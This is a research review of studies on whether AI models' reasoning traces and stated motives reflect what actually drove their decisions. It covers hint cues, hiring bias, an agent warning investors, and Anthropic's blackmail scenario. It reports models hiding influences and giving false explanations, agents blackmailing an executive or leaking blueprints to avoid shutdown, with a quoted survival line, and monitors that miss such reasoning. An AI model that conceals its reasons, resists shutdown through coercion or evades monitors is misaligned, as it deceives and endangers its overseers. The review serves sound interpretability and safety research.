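A model can score low on this measure either because it rarely follows cues or because it usually mentions the ones it follows. How often a model followed cues did not track how often it mentioned them. Gemini 3 Flash followed the simple cue more often than any other model but was about average in how often it failed to mention it. GPT-5.5 followed the cue moderately often and was the most likely to leave it unmentioned.

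Dhoot and colleagues also tried cues that a model had to decode, for example by adding up the positions of letters in the alphabet. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues had argued in 2025 that a model must write out any calculation it can't do internally, so it can't follow such a cue without showing the calculation. For most of the eleven models, the rate of following cues without showing the calculation fell to about the level expected by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed the harder cues often, but almost always wrote out the calculation. When a model ignored a cue, the experiment can't show whether it was unable to decode the cue or chose not to use it. For harder cues, the judge checked only whether the text contained the calculation, so a model could pass without saying that the calculation was the reason for its answer.

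The same team followed one model, OLMo 3, through its stages of training, using 100 questions and 20 runs of each. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the model hid the simple cue in 43% of the cases where it followed the cue, corrected for chance. The next stage, which trained it on pairs of better and worse responses, raised the hiding rate to 57%, while the model followed the cue less often. However, the finished model mentioned the metadata in 76% of the transcripts that counted as hiding the cue, often to discuss another field, which gave the question's success rate. Whether this counts as disclosure depends on how disclosure is defined.

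### Asking the model directly

A model might leave a cue out of its reasoning simply because nobody asked about it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models about a cue they had placed inside the chain of thought, so that the models continued from it as if they had written it themselves. The models had to write short lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without an inserted cue, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models included the expected item (Einstein, in this example) in more than 99% of their lists.

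The researchers planted one of two reasons to leave an expected item out of a list. One was hostile and absurd (Einstein was human, and the writer hated humans). The other sounded plausible, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. After the hostile reason, the expected item appeared in only 26% of DeepSeek-R1's lists and 8% of each Qwen model's. The researchers then asked each model why it had not mentioned the item.

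| Model | Disclosed the hostile reason | Disclosed the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The models usually gave another explanation, for instance that Einstein overshadows other scientists. An answer counted as disclosure only if it repeated the planted reason and accepted it as the model's own. This standard is fairly strict, so the disclosure rates may be too low. They may also be too low because some runs had no omission to explain. Hao and colleagues report one follow-up answer for each of the 30,000 runs with planted text, but in 44% of DeepSeek-R1's runs with a plausible reason, the model had still listed the item, such as Einstein.

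Still, the experiment shows that asking a model afterwards does not make up for a chain of thought that omits what influenced the answer. The cause was in the model's own reasoning text, but when asked to explain, the model mostly named something else.

### Names on job applications

A planted cue indicates which answer to give. Few things in an agent's ordinary work do that, but some still shift its decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide whether to interview job applicants, using 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions. A language model proposed attributes that might matter and wrote two versions of each application that differed in only one attribute. For gender, the edits mostly changed names and pronouns. Five of the seven models gave more interviews to the female version, and five gave more to the version with a Black-sounding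 name. The differences were about 3 to 5 percentage points.

The models seldom gave these attributes as reasons. Arcuschin and colleagues call an influence unverbalized if the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped. They count even a remark that gender is "not a factor" as a citation. GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related attribute in 6% of its ordinary responses. Grok 4.1 Fast was an exception, mentioning it in 67.5%. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on hiring and concludes that models almost never mention such biases.

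The 30% threshold is hard to interpret, because the models saw each version of an application only once and some decisions flip by chance. Claude Sonnet 4's decisions on loans, from the same study, show how much this matters. The model approved members of minority religions 3.7 points more often across 2,500 applications, and cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped pairs. If $b$ pairs flipped in favour of the minority applicant and $c$ pairs flipped the other way, the usual test statistic for such data is

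$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

The effect implies that $b - c$, the difference between the number of flips in each direction, is about 92, and the reported p-value implies that $z$ is about 4.9. That gives roughly 350 flipped pairs, 220 in one direction and 130 in the other. If the 130 were accidents, a similar number of the 220 probably were too, so religion caused only about 90 flips. A model that cited religion in only those cases would cite it in 26% of the flipped pairs, and the influence would still count as unverbalized. Claude cited religion in 12.4%, about half as often. So it left out some of religion's influence, but much less than the 12.4% figure suggests.

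### Does omission mean deception?

Failing to mention a hint is deceptive only if the model represented the hint's influence in some form and withheld it. A low rate of mentioning hints cannot show this on its own.

Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that training makes models less likely to disclose that they used privileged information. On logic problems, their models acknowledged a leaked answer in 1–3% of responses and a professor's answer in 17–47%. In Young's study, however, models acknowledged a stolen answer more often than any other cue, and much more often than a professor's answer. If models generally tended to leave improper influences out of their explanations, the stolen answer should have had one of the lowest rates.

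Hao and colleagues found that while the models gave their false explanations, internal activity patterns that researchers associate with deception and sycophancy were strongly active. This is more direct evidence of deception than a failure to mention the planted text, although the hateful text may itself have activated those patterns. Comparing honest and false explanations given after the same planted text would help show whether the text or the deception activated them.

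In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) dispute an earlier step in the argument, the inference that a chain of thought is unfaithful if it omits a cue. They argue that a model's computation involves a vast number of operations, and any readable text has to leave most of them out. A chain of thought that doesn't mention the professor may therefore be incomplete and still reflect how the model reached its answer.

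They first reproduced the usual result, with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters leaving out the cue in at least 80% of switched answers. Then they applied two other tests to the transcripts that left it out. In the first, they replaced the chain of thought with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. It did in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. In the second, they altered the model's parameters so that it unlearned one reasoning step at a time. For Llama-3.2-3B, unlearning at least one of the steps changed the answer in at least half of the transcripts they could test.

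Both tests measure whether the reasoning affects the answer. The results are good evidence that it can, but they do not show that someone reading the reasoning would learn about the cue.

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that a model may leave out a cue because it had too little room to mention everything, in which case further attempts should sometimes mention the cue. They generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ switched answers mentions the cue. With the professor's hint and $k = 16$, the chance was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B and below 50% for the two Llama models. For metadata and visual cues, it barely rose with $k$.

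A rise with $k$ is weak evidence for their explanation, because it would happen with any model that mentions the cue now and then. If each response does so independently with probability $q$, the chance of at least one mention in $k$ responses is

$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

With $q = 0.13$ and $k = 16$, this is 0.89. A model that left the professor out of 87% of its transcripts would therefore match Gemma's result, but someone checking an agent's decision usually has only one transcript. Lack of space is also hard to reconcile with the flat curves for metadata, or with Chen and colleagues' finding that transcripts that omitted the cue were longer than those that mentioned it.

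Their most useful experiment divides the cue's influence into two parts. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the question with the cue. Let $c$ and $c_h$ be the chains of thought that the model wrote for each, and $p_h$ the probability of the cued answer. The direct effect adds the cue but keeps the old reasoning. The indirect effect leaves the cue out but supplies the reasoning that the model wrote under its influence:

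$$\text{Direct} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\big], \qquad \text{Indirect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\big]$$

For the professor's hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero in all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the researchers used only reasoning that an automatic judge had classified as not mentioning the hint. The judge missed 69% of the real mentions, and the researchers' own annotations agreed with only 36% of the mentions it reported. The researchers repeated the two earlier tests, but not this one, on transcripts that contained no words from the hint, and the results held.

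A hint can change a model's answer by prompting an argument that never mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava count this in favour of chains of thought, because the text is part of the process that produces the answer. But a reader still can't tell from the text what prompted the argument.

### Moving the reasoning to a prompt without the hint

Macar and colleagues traced how such an argument builds up, sentence by sentence. They asked a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 each of a set of MMLU questions 100 times with a professor's hint towards a wrong answer and 100 times without it. For 40 of the questions, the hint raised the share of responses giving that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each of these 40, they picked one transcript that gave the hinted answer and did not mention the hint.

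The researchers cut each transcript off after its first sentence, placed that sentence under the same question without the hint, and let the model finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. In most cases, the share of completions that gave the hinted answer rose gradually as they included more of the text. It didn't jump at one sentence, as it should have if the hint had produced one decisive false step. Nor did the model turn back, as it should have without the hint in view if the reasoning had been plainly bad.

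On the nudged reasoning account, a hint slightly influences many of the choices a model makes as it reasons, such as which fact to recall, how to phrase it and whether to reconsider. In the full set of transcripts, the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, was 30% less frequent when the hint was present. If this account is right, a transcript may not contain any one sentence that could be identified as a lie.

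Part of the gradual rise would appear even without a hint, because Macar and colleagues chose transcripts that ended in the hinted answer, and longer portions of any argument tend to make its final answer more likely. A comparison with transcripts that reached the same wrong answer without the hint would show how much of the rise is due to the hint. The result for "Wait" does not have this problem, because that comparison uses all the transcripts.

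The same team looked for nudging in hiring decisions. Qwen3-8B evaluated résumés for an IT job under four names, chosen to suggest a Black or white man or woman. The researchers picked eight résumés on which its decisions varied, collected 500 chains of thought for each résumé and name, and had the model continue once from every sentence. They then grouped similar sentences together. The effect of a group $C$ is the average change in the chance of an interview when the model writes one of its sentences $s_i$:

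$$\text{Effect}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{s_i \in C}\big[P(\text{yes} \mid s_1, \dots, s_i) - P(\text{yes} \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})\big]$$

Remarks that the candidate was overqualified were among the most damaging. Sentences that improved a candidate's chances tended to appear more often for Black women than for white men, which matches the direction of the bias in the decisions. The correlation was weak ($r = 0.25$), but in a separate regression, the kinds of sentence that appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the effect of race and gender. That regression only compares transcripts the model happened to write, so it can't show that the sentences caused the difference.

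If this account is right, "overqualified" is one of the model's reasons for rejecting a white man, and a resampling test would confirm it. But the stated reasoning doesn't mention that the model might not have called a Black woman with the same résumé overqualified. A stated reason can therefore pass a causal test and still mislead the reader about how the model treats applicants.

### From quiz questions to agents

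All eleven models tested in 2026 followed a simple cue without acknowledging it, and did so more often than chance would explain. So when an agent's note doesn't mention a rude message or a remark about unchecked logs, that is little evidence that the message or remark had no influence.

The percentages don't transfer to agents. A researcher who plants one cue knows what to look for in the transcript and which answer would reveal the cue's influence. An agent reads hundreds of elements that nobody planted, several of which may push in the same direction, and it can respond in ways that no list of options anticipates. For example, the remark about unchecked logs in the funding-email task contains no recommendation, so it might lead the agent to warn investors, word the warning differently, or skip a step that nobody would miss.

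The quiz questions also have correct answers, so a cue that moves the model to a wrong one is clearly a bad influence, and the model might conceal it for that reason. Much of what influences an agent is legitimate. A refund agent might cite a fraud flag more readily than a model cites a stolen answer key, because the flag is a legitimate consideration. But the agent might still leave the flag out of its explanation, because the file contains many other considerations.

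Hint studies examine only cases where the hint changed the answer, so they also can't detect the opposite error, in which a model cites something that made no difference. The refund agent apparently made this error when it cited its policy clause.

The transplant experiment matters most for anyone who tests an agent by resampling from the middle of a run. The saved reasoning can carry the fraud flag's influence even if it never mentions fraud, so deleting the flag at that point may have little effect even when the flag decided the outcome. Measuring the full effect requires removing the flag before the agent first reads it and rerunning the task from there.

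## Which stated motives mattered when an agent warned investors?

Aditya and Gerson edited the files of the funding-email task before the agent read them and reran the task from the start. They also asked the agent for its reasons in several ways, which allows an unusually direct comparison between its stated motives and the measured effects of the edits.

### The scenario

The company in the scenario, SkyWatch, sells a drone monitoring system. Its legal review reports that 73% of revenue comes from the agency in Myanmar, which uses the system to track the Rohingya, a persecuted minority. In one quarter, the system flagged more than 15,000 people. The email to investors is due to go out the same day.

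Kimi K2.5 then either adds a warning to the email, improves the email without adding a warning, or ends the task without editing anything. It ended the task in fewer than 10% of runs, although the setup makes clear that the email will go out anyway. Gemini 3 Pro, the judge, found a warning in 65% of runs. When Aditya and Gerson replaced the surveillance with mundane content, no run contained a warning. When they replaced it with good news, the agent cited the review to strengthen the pitch. The agent was therefore reacting to the review's content, not to the mere presence of a legal document.

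These rates exclude the runs in which the agent wrote that it might be in a test, which were less than 10% of the runs in every experiment.

### Citation rates and effects

After reading transcripts, Aditya and Gerson listed motives that might explain the warnings and wrote an edit for most of these motives. The citation rates below come from the agent's audit notes in runs where it warned the investors.

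| Possible reason | Citation rate | Edit | Warnings after the edit | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting investors | 100% | Reverse the passage on investor risks, so that it promises no risk | 54% | 11 |
| Legal compliance | 97% | Add a section that finds the operations lawful | 56% | 9 |
| Ethical concerns | 84% | Change the surveillance of people to surveillance of vehicles | 35% | 30 |
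| Unsupervised workflow | Not reported | Delete the sentence saying that people rarely check the logs | 51% | 14 |
| Protecting the company | Not reported | Add that telling investors would cause the company significant damage | 64% | 1 |

Elsewhere in the study, Aditya and Gerson report citation rates of 97% for investor protection, 96% for legal compliance and, listed separately, 72% for human rights. In both sets of figures, the agent cited ethical concerns less often than investors or the law, yet the ethical edit had by far the largest effect of the three. The rank correlation between citation rate and effect is −0.5, the same as in the refund example, and it is just as uninformative with only three motives. The citation rates are also bunched near the top of the scale, and a motive that appears in every note can't help anyone work out which motive mattered most.

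Aditya and Gerson plot 95% intervals, but the only run count they report for this task is 70, the number of warnings they followed up with questions. If those were all the warnings from the unedited task, that task ran about 108 times. With 108 runs on each side of a comparison, the margin of error for each effect would be about 13 points. The ethical effect would lie between 17 and 43 points, and the workflow effect between 1 and 27. The investor and legal effects could be zero.

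Aditya and Gerson say the ethical edit had roughly three times the effect of any other single edit. This fits the investor edit (2.7 times) and the legal edit (3.3 times), but the ethical edit had only about twice the effect of the workflow edit. The ethical edit's effect is still probably the largest in the table, since the warning rate was 16 points lower after it than after the workflow edit, slightly more than the margin of error.

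The agent warned investors more often when its instructions mentioned that people rarely checked the logs, which may seem surprising. Some transcripts suggest this was because the agent took the remark to mean that nobody else would catch the problem before the email went out. Aditya and Gerson therefore class this workflow remark as an enabling factor. In support, they note that it made no difference when the legal review was mundane, because the agent never warned anyone in that version.

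However, that control can't separate enabling factors from motives, because even an agent that strongly wanted to protect investors would give no warnings if the review contained nothing to disclose. The classification depends mainly on what the agent wrote about the remark, and on the fact that unchecked logs are not in themselves a reason to warn an investor.

### What each edit changed

The effects of the edits in the table are hard to compare because the ethical edit replaces facts, whereas the investor and legal edits offer reassurance that the agent may doubt. If the agent cared a great deal about investors but did not believe they could safely fund the surveillance of a persecuted minority, the investor edit would have had little effect, and investor protection would wrongly look unimportant.

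For the legal edit, Aditya and Gerson had the judge check the chains of thought to see whether the agent accepted the new section's reassurance that the operations were lawful. The agent often described them as lawful, and in about 20% of runs it also used this as a reason to keep quiet. The 9-point effect therefore reflects both the removal of a reason to warn investors and the addition of a reason to keep quiet.

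With the legal section included, the agent warned investors in 65% of runs, and the judge found that legal concerns contributed to a warning in 46% of runs. If the warning had depended on those concerns every time, removing the section would have cut the warning rate to 19%, but it fell only to 56%. In most of the runs where the judge found that legal concerns contributed, then, the agent probably had another sufficient reason to warn, or those concerns mattered less than its reasoning suggested.

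The importance of the law also varied with the scenario. In one variant, the company's client watched people it planned to move off their land for government infrastructure. The agent warned investors in 62% of runs. A section citing specific statutes lowered this to 46%, and a general statement that everything was lawful lowered it to 33%. This 29-point drop is almost as large as the ethical effect in the original task. Aditya and Gerson do not know why the general statement had a larger effect than the specific statutes, but the judge found that the agent used lawfulness as a reason for silence in 43% of the runs with the general statement.

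In another variant, the company helped its clients find new nicotine users among young adults. The agent warned investors in 75% of runs, and neither kind of legal assurance lowered the rate by more than 9 percentage points. Legal concerns contributed to a warning in only 14% of runs. This is good evidence that the agent doesn't need to suspect a crime to warn someone. Legal compliance can therefore rank near the bottom of the motives in one scenario and near the top in a similar one.

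The ethical edit has the opposite problem, because it removes more than the ethical issue. Watching vehicles is less likely than watching a minority to break the law or embarrass an investor, so some of the 30 points may be due to the legal and investor motives. After the edit, the agent's audit notes no longer mentioned human rights, and mentions of ethical concerns fell from 84% to 26%, while the agent cited the law and investors' interests more often. The edit therefore removed most of what it was meant to remove and left the agent able to cite the other motives, but the notes don't show whether those motives had become weaker.

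The remaining 26% may reflect how broad the category is. In one transcript, the agent objected on ethical grounds to both the surveillance and an email that misled investors. Changing people to vehicles removes only the first objection.

### Warnings by recipient

Aditya and Gerson also changed who would receive the email, while leaving the surveillance and everything else in the files as it was.

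| Recipient | Share of runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| Company's board | 88% |
| New investors | 65% |
| Company considering an acquisition | 56% |
| Reporter | 29% |
| Licensing regulator | 23% |
| Internal newsletter | 16% |
| Landlords | 11% |

The spread is too wide to come from sampling error alone. Even with only 50 runs per recipient, the 36-point gap between investors and the reporter would have a margin of error of about 18 points.

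Aditya and Gerson conclude that the agent's main motive was to protect recipients who were about to make a financial decision on incomplete information. They argue that it would have warned the reporter and the regulator more often if its main motive had been to hold the company to account, and would have warned everyone at more similar rates if ethics had been its only motive.

This result changes how much investor protection, the motive the agent cited most, appears to have mattered. When Aditya and Gerson reversed the passage on investor risks, investor protection seemed to account for 11 points of the warning rate. When they replaced the investors with landlords, the rate fell by 54 points, almost twice the ethical effect. Their conclusion that the agent over-reports investor protection relative to its influence is therefore too simple. The first edit supports it, but judged by the second,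 the notes that cite investors in every warning look about right.

Changing the recipient, though, changes whether a warning would breach confidentiality as well as who might lose money. The legal review was an internal document awaiting a decision by executives. In one run where the agent kept quiet, it gave this as a reason and wrote that disclosure was a matter for "human leadership". The agent could show the review to the board without leaking it, because the board is the company's leadership, but telling a reporter would be a serious breach of confidence. Confidentiality would therefore explain the warning rates for both the board and the reporter, and why the regulator received so few warnings.

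An easy test of this explanation would be to add a line saying that the executives had approved the review for release. Warnings to the reporter and the regulator should then rise towards the rate for investors if confidentiality had held the agent back, but stay low if the agent cared mainly about recipients' money.

The low rate of warnings to landlords is also weaker evidence against an ethical motive than it seems. A person appalled by their employer's conduct might still not mention it in a letter about the lease. The surveillance may make the agent want to warn someone, while the recipient may determine whether it thinks a warning is appropriate.

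### Reasons that cover for one another

Changing the company's country from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the warning rate only from 65% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Aditya and Gerson then made the same change after removing other reasons to warn. They first applied the ethical and legal edits together, and in some runs they also deleted the review's statement that the company's investor materials called the relationship "regional security services" without naming the client.

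| | Sentence about investor materials kept | Sentence deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 18% | 19% |
| Sweden | 13% | 3% |

Deleting the sentence made no difference while the company was in Myanmar, and moving the company to Sweden made little difference while the sentence was there. When Aditya and Gerson made both changes, warnings almost disappeared. Either a troubling country or a misleading description of the client seems to have been enough to produce most of the remaining warnings. This is overdetermination, in which a decision has several causes that are each sufficient, so removing only one doesn't change it.

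With 108 runs in each cell, the 16-point effect of the country in the right-hand column would be clearly above zero. But it would exceed the 5-point effect in the left-hand column by 11 points, with a margin of error of about 13, so the pattern is plausible but could still be due to chance.

A simple model shows how overlap of this kind affects the main table. Suppose that each reason $k$ independently leads to a warning with probability $q_k$, and that the agent warns if at least one of them does. If $P$ is the warning rate with every reason present and $P_{-k}$ the rate without reason $k$, then

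$$P = 1 - \prod_k (1 - q_k), \qquad q_k = 1 - \frac{1 - P}{1 - P_{-k}}$$

For investor protection, $q_k = 1 - 0.35/0.46$, or about 24%. On this model, concern for investors would be enough to produce a warning in 24% of runs. Its measured effect is only 11 points because in more than half of those runs some other reason would have produced a warning anyway. For ethics and the law, $q_k$ is 46% and 20%. Ethics still ranks first, but its $q_k$ is only about twice that of the other motives, while its measured effect is about three times theirs.

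The model also predicts the result of making the ethical and legal edits together:

$$1 - \frac{(1 - 0.35)(1 - 0.56)}{1 - 0.65} \approx 18\%$$

The observed rate was 18%, lower than the 26% given by subtracting the two separate effects from 65%. The samples are too small for one match to prove much, and the model is wrong about the effect of the country. It predicts warnings in 14% of runs for a Swedish company without the sentence about investor materials, but the observed rate was 3%. Still, the model shows why an auditor should not dismiss a stated motive just because removing it alone has a small effect. The fairest test of investor protection as a motive would be to reverse the passage on investor risks in the version about vehicles, which lacks the strongest competing reason.

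### Four ways of asking

The agent usually cited several motives in each audit note, which made the notes the least selective source of stated motives. The notes differed more between outcomes on the agent's assigned task, the one motive that argues for silence. The agent cited it in 93% of the runs in which it kept quiet and 25% of those in which it warned investors. Aditya and Gerson did not write an edit for this motive, so its influence on the decision is unknown. Requiring the notes seems to have changed little. The shift in warning rates was within the margin of error, and the agent never mentioned the requirement in its reasoning in 84% of runs.

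Aditya and Gerson also stopped some runs just before the agent began reasoning about the legal review, and asked the model what it would do. In 78% of cases the model said it would warn the investors, but it actually warned them in 65% of runs. It again endorsed many motives. Aditya and Gerson suggest that a model answering a question is free of the task's pressures, such as the instruction to make the pitch compelling. If so, an answer given outside the task would describe the model's values better than it describes the model's behavior.

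In a forced ranking of five motives after runs with a warning, the model put human rights first most often, followed by legal compliance, professional integrity, investor protection and risk mitigation. Among the motives tested, the human rights edit also had the largest effect.

Only the top place in the ranking can be checked in this way. Legal compliance came second, but its effect of 9 points can't be distinguished from the 11 points for investors or the roughly 10 for risk mitigation. The list had five entries, so a model that picked its top motive at random would have put human rights first one time in five.

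The model may also have found the right answer without insight into its own decision. In the third-person version, it ranked the motives for a complete run that it had not just produced, and the order was the same. Aditya and Gerson take this stability as support for the ranking, but it also suggests that anyone who read the transcript, or knew what the company was doing, might rank human rights first. To test this, researchers could ask for a ranking in the relocation scenario, where a general legal assurance had an effect of 29 points. If the ranking reflects influence, legal compliance should score higher there than in the original task.

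The forced choice about investors gave the most lopsided result. When Aditya and Gerson asked the model why it had wanted to tell an investor in particular, it chose protecting the investor rather than holding the company to account after all 70 warnings. With 70 answers, the true share is very probably above 94%, so sample size isn't the weakness of this result.

The question is a greater concern because it presupposes that something about the investor mattered and leaves human rights out of the named options. The result therefore doesn't contradict the ranking, which is about why the agent disclosed the surveillance, not why it told this recipient. The answers do agree with the low warning rates for the reporter and the regulator. But the model answered with its earlier reasoning still in its context, and that reasoning often discussed harm to investors. Aditya and Gerson treat the answers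 only as corroboration.

As a further check, researchers could ask the same question after the runs in which the agent warned the reporter, who has no money at stake and is an obvious person to tell in order to hold the company to account. If the model still said it wanted to protect the recipient, its 70 answers about investors would be very weak evidence of why it warned them.

### Lessons for eliciting reasons

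The study gives some support to asking a model to rank its motives instead of just listing them, because the motive the model ranked first was the one whose removal mattered most. Asking about one specific contrast, such as why the agent warned an investor and not a regulator, has a further advantage because a researcher can check the answer by changing one thing in the context.

Both formats limit the agent to the options the researcher lists. Aditya and Gerson's ranking did not include the remark about unchecked logs, although deleting that remark had a larger effect than the investor edit or the legal edit. The agent often mentioned the remark in its chain of thought. So investigators need to read the transcripts before they write the options, and they should include circumstances as well as motives.

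The evidence for preferring rankings is thin, because it is one correct first place for one model. If a ranking of five motives also put the strongest one first in two more scenarios, each with a different strongest motive, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since random rankings would get all three right only 1 time in 125. In one of the new scenarios, the strongest motive should be discreditable. Human rights was an easy motive for the model to rank first, and it might be less likely to rank a wish to avoid work first.

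Adding a second model would not have been easy. DeepSeek V3.2 never warned the investors in this task, so there was no warning to explain. This also shows that the scenario doesn't cause every model that reads the review to warn the investors.

The choice of scenario probably made the audit notes look worse than they would in ordinary work. *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, a companion to the study, advises researchers to be wary of putting effort into a scenario if the model's reasoning immediately suggests one dominant explanation. This leaves scenarios in which the agent mentions many motives at once. In a routine task with one obvious reason, a note might identify that reason correctly.

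The different formats also provide less independent support than their number suggests. *Model Incrimination*, the later paper from this line of work, relies on agreement between independent experiments, because nobody has direct access to the true reason for an action. But Aditya and Gerson drew the five motives in the ranking from their own earlier analysis, and the model answered the first-person questions with its original reasoning in its context. An argument could therefore shape the notes, the ranking and the forced choice just by being prominent in the transcripts. This problem affects the reruns with edited files much less, so the agreement between the ranking and the ethical edit is stronger evidence than any agreement among the agent's own answers.

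*If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* defines a motivation as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across a variety of contexts. By that definition, the funding email alone can't establish that Kimi K2.5 is motivated by human rights. The relocation and nicotine variants add two contexts, and the agent warned investors in most runs of both. However, for those variants, Aditya and Gerson report only edits about the law. Replacing the people in them with something harmless, as the vehicle edit did, would show whether ethical concerns have a similar effect there.

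## Do ablations confirm what agents say about self-preservation and consistency?

The funding-email agent's strongest motive was concern for human rights, which is a good motive. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, agents cited their own survival, a motive that would worry anyone who deploys them.

### A threat to the agent and a conflict of goals

Anthropic cast each of 16 models, all from 2025 or earlier, as Alex, the email agent that discovers an executive's affair and his plan to shut the agent down. In the main version, Alex had instructions to serve American interests, but the emails showed that the company's leaders now wanted a global focus. The executive, Kyle, intended to wipe Alex that afternoon and replace it with a system that shared the new goals. The researchers also removed honest ways to prevent the shutdown. Colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, the chief executive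 was unreachable, and anyone who succeeded Kyle would share his views.

Some agents mentioned their own survival in their reasoning. GPT-4.5 wrote of an "explicit imminent threat of termination to my existence" and decided to use Kyle's affair as leverage.

To separate the threat from the conflict of goals, Anthropic removed one at a time. In the threat-only version, Alex had no assigned goal and the new system had the same priorities as the old one. In the conflict-only version, the emails included a guarantee that nobody would replace Alex. The misdeed was also different in that version, where Alex could leak confidential defence blueprints to a company that claimed to share its goal. Each rate below comes from 100 runs.

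| Model | Blackmail with threat and conflict | Blackmail with threat only | Leak with conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 | 67% | 6% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |

With neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and one model leaked the blueprints once.

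GPT-4.5 blackmailed Kyle in only 6% of runs when nothing but its existence was at stake, although its remark about its existence suggests that the threat of termination was the deciding factor. It apparently needed a goal to defend as well, and may have sought survival mainly as a means to that goal. The table doesn't show how much the threat added when a goal was also at stake, because the last column counts a different act. Anthropic does report how often Claude Opus 4 leaked information with and without a threat when there was a goal conflict. It leaked in 96% of runs with the threat, 39 percentage points more than without it. Part of that gap may have another cause, because the version without a threat also made clear that leaking would not increase the model's influence at the company.

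Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually resorted to blackmail even without a conflict of goals. In this version, some models doubted that the new system really had the same priorities. Others asserted that self-preservation was critical, or cited a made-up ethical framework that permitted it. No ablation can test that last reason, because the context contains no such framework to remove. Anthropic thinks the blackmail may have come from a mixture of a desire to survive, a mistaken belief that the agent's survival served the company, and suspicion of the setup.

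The threat alone raised Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 0% to 86%. But removing the threat also removes any use for blackmail, since an agent that nobody plans to wipe has nothing to demand from Kyle. A more informative edit would change the emails so that the planned wipe targets another program. An agent concerned with its own survival should then leave Kyle alone, while one that thinks the wipe would hurt the company might still threaten him.

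Anthropic designed the scenario to show that models can choose such acts without any instruction to cause harm. The team revised the prompts until two Claude models misbehaved more often, so the rates don't estimate how often agents would blackmail people in ordinary work. Critics object that the emails read like a story written to end in blackmail. They argue that a model trained to predict text writes the scene that fits the story, including the lines about survival. Anthropic concedes that putting so many important facts side by side may have inclined the models to use all of them.

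An agent that blackmails someone to complete a story still shows that agents can blackmail people, but this objection makes it harder to infer a motive. Presenting the same threat in a dull, realistic set of emails should change the agent's behavior if it was playing a part, but not if it was trying to survive.

### Deleting sentences about survival

Macar and colleagues tested the stated reason itself. They gave four reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, a close variant of the scenario and collected, for each model, 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail. They cut each chain off just before every sentence in turn and had the model continue from that point 100 times. An automatic judge sorted the outcomes into six classes, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

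A model can undo this kind of deletion by writing the same idea again a few lines later. If the researchers remove "My primary goal is survival", the new text may soon include a line about preventing the wipe at all costs. So they looked for the closest match in the new text, resampled from there, and repeated this until nothing similar appeared. An idea's resilience is the number of rounds it lasts.

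Their second measure, which they call counterfactual++ importance, uses only the continuations in which the idea never returned:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \geq i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\big]$$

$S_i$ is the original sentence, $T_j$ is the sentence at position $j$ of a new continuation, and $\not\approx$ means that two sentences differ in meaning. $A$ is the outcome with the original sentence, and $A'$ is the outcome without it. The measure is zero if completely removing the idea does not change how the runs end.

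Declarations about survival had the lowest resilience of any category in all four models, lasting about one to four rounds. Their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003. If the only possible outcomes were blackmail and no blackmail, at even odds, that would be a shift of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan mattered more. Adding declarations about survival to the reasoning also had almost no effect on blackmail.

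This result appeared only with the stricter measure. When Macar and colleagues removed each sentence only once and let the idea return, every category looked about equally important.

The researchers conclude that the declarations work more as rationalisations than as causes of the blackmail. They call this a null finding and do not claim it settles whether the models were acting to preserve themselves.

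That caution is necessary because deleting a sentence about survival leaves the threat in the context. In every continuation, the model still saw the emails announcing the wipe and an instruction to consider what the situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals. It could respond to either without first writing a sentence about survival. In Anthropic's version, the threat alone raised DeepSeek-R1's blackmail rate from 0% to 66%. The prompts differ somewhat, but the two results are compatible, because the threat can have a large effect on what the model does even if the model's sentences about the threat have almost none.

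The researchers' sentence categories also leave room for a survival motive. One example they give of a plan is threatening Kyle with exposure "unless he cancels the wipe". An agent that writes this already wants to stop the wipe, whether or not it has declared that survival comes first. They also class a sentence about the agent's decommissioning in less than seven minutes as urgency. Removing every declaration therefore leaves much of the agent's reasoning about its survival intact, including some in the category that mattered most.

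The experiment is good evidence that an agent's declarations of self-preservation barely affect whether it blackmails someone. A monitor that searches transcripts for these declarations could therefore miss agents that don't make them but might be just as likely to commit blackmail.

### Edits a model would not have written itself

The near-zero effect might have resulted from clumsy editing, since a model can ignore a sentence that doesn't fit its reasoning. Macar and colleagues examined this by inserting sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as an expression of doubt, a question about ethics or a suggestion to pause.

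Some of these insertions were off-policy, meaning that the model would probably not have written them at that point. The researchers wrote some of these by hand and took others from other models or from the same model's reasoning in a different run. For the on-policy insertions, they had the model generate many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning.

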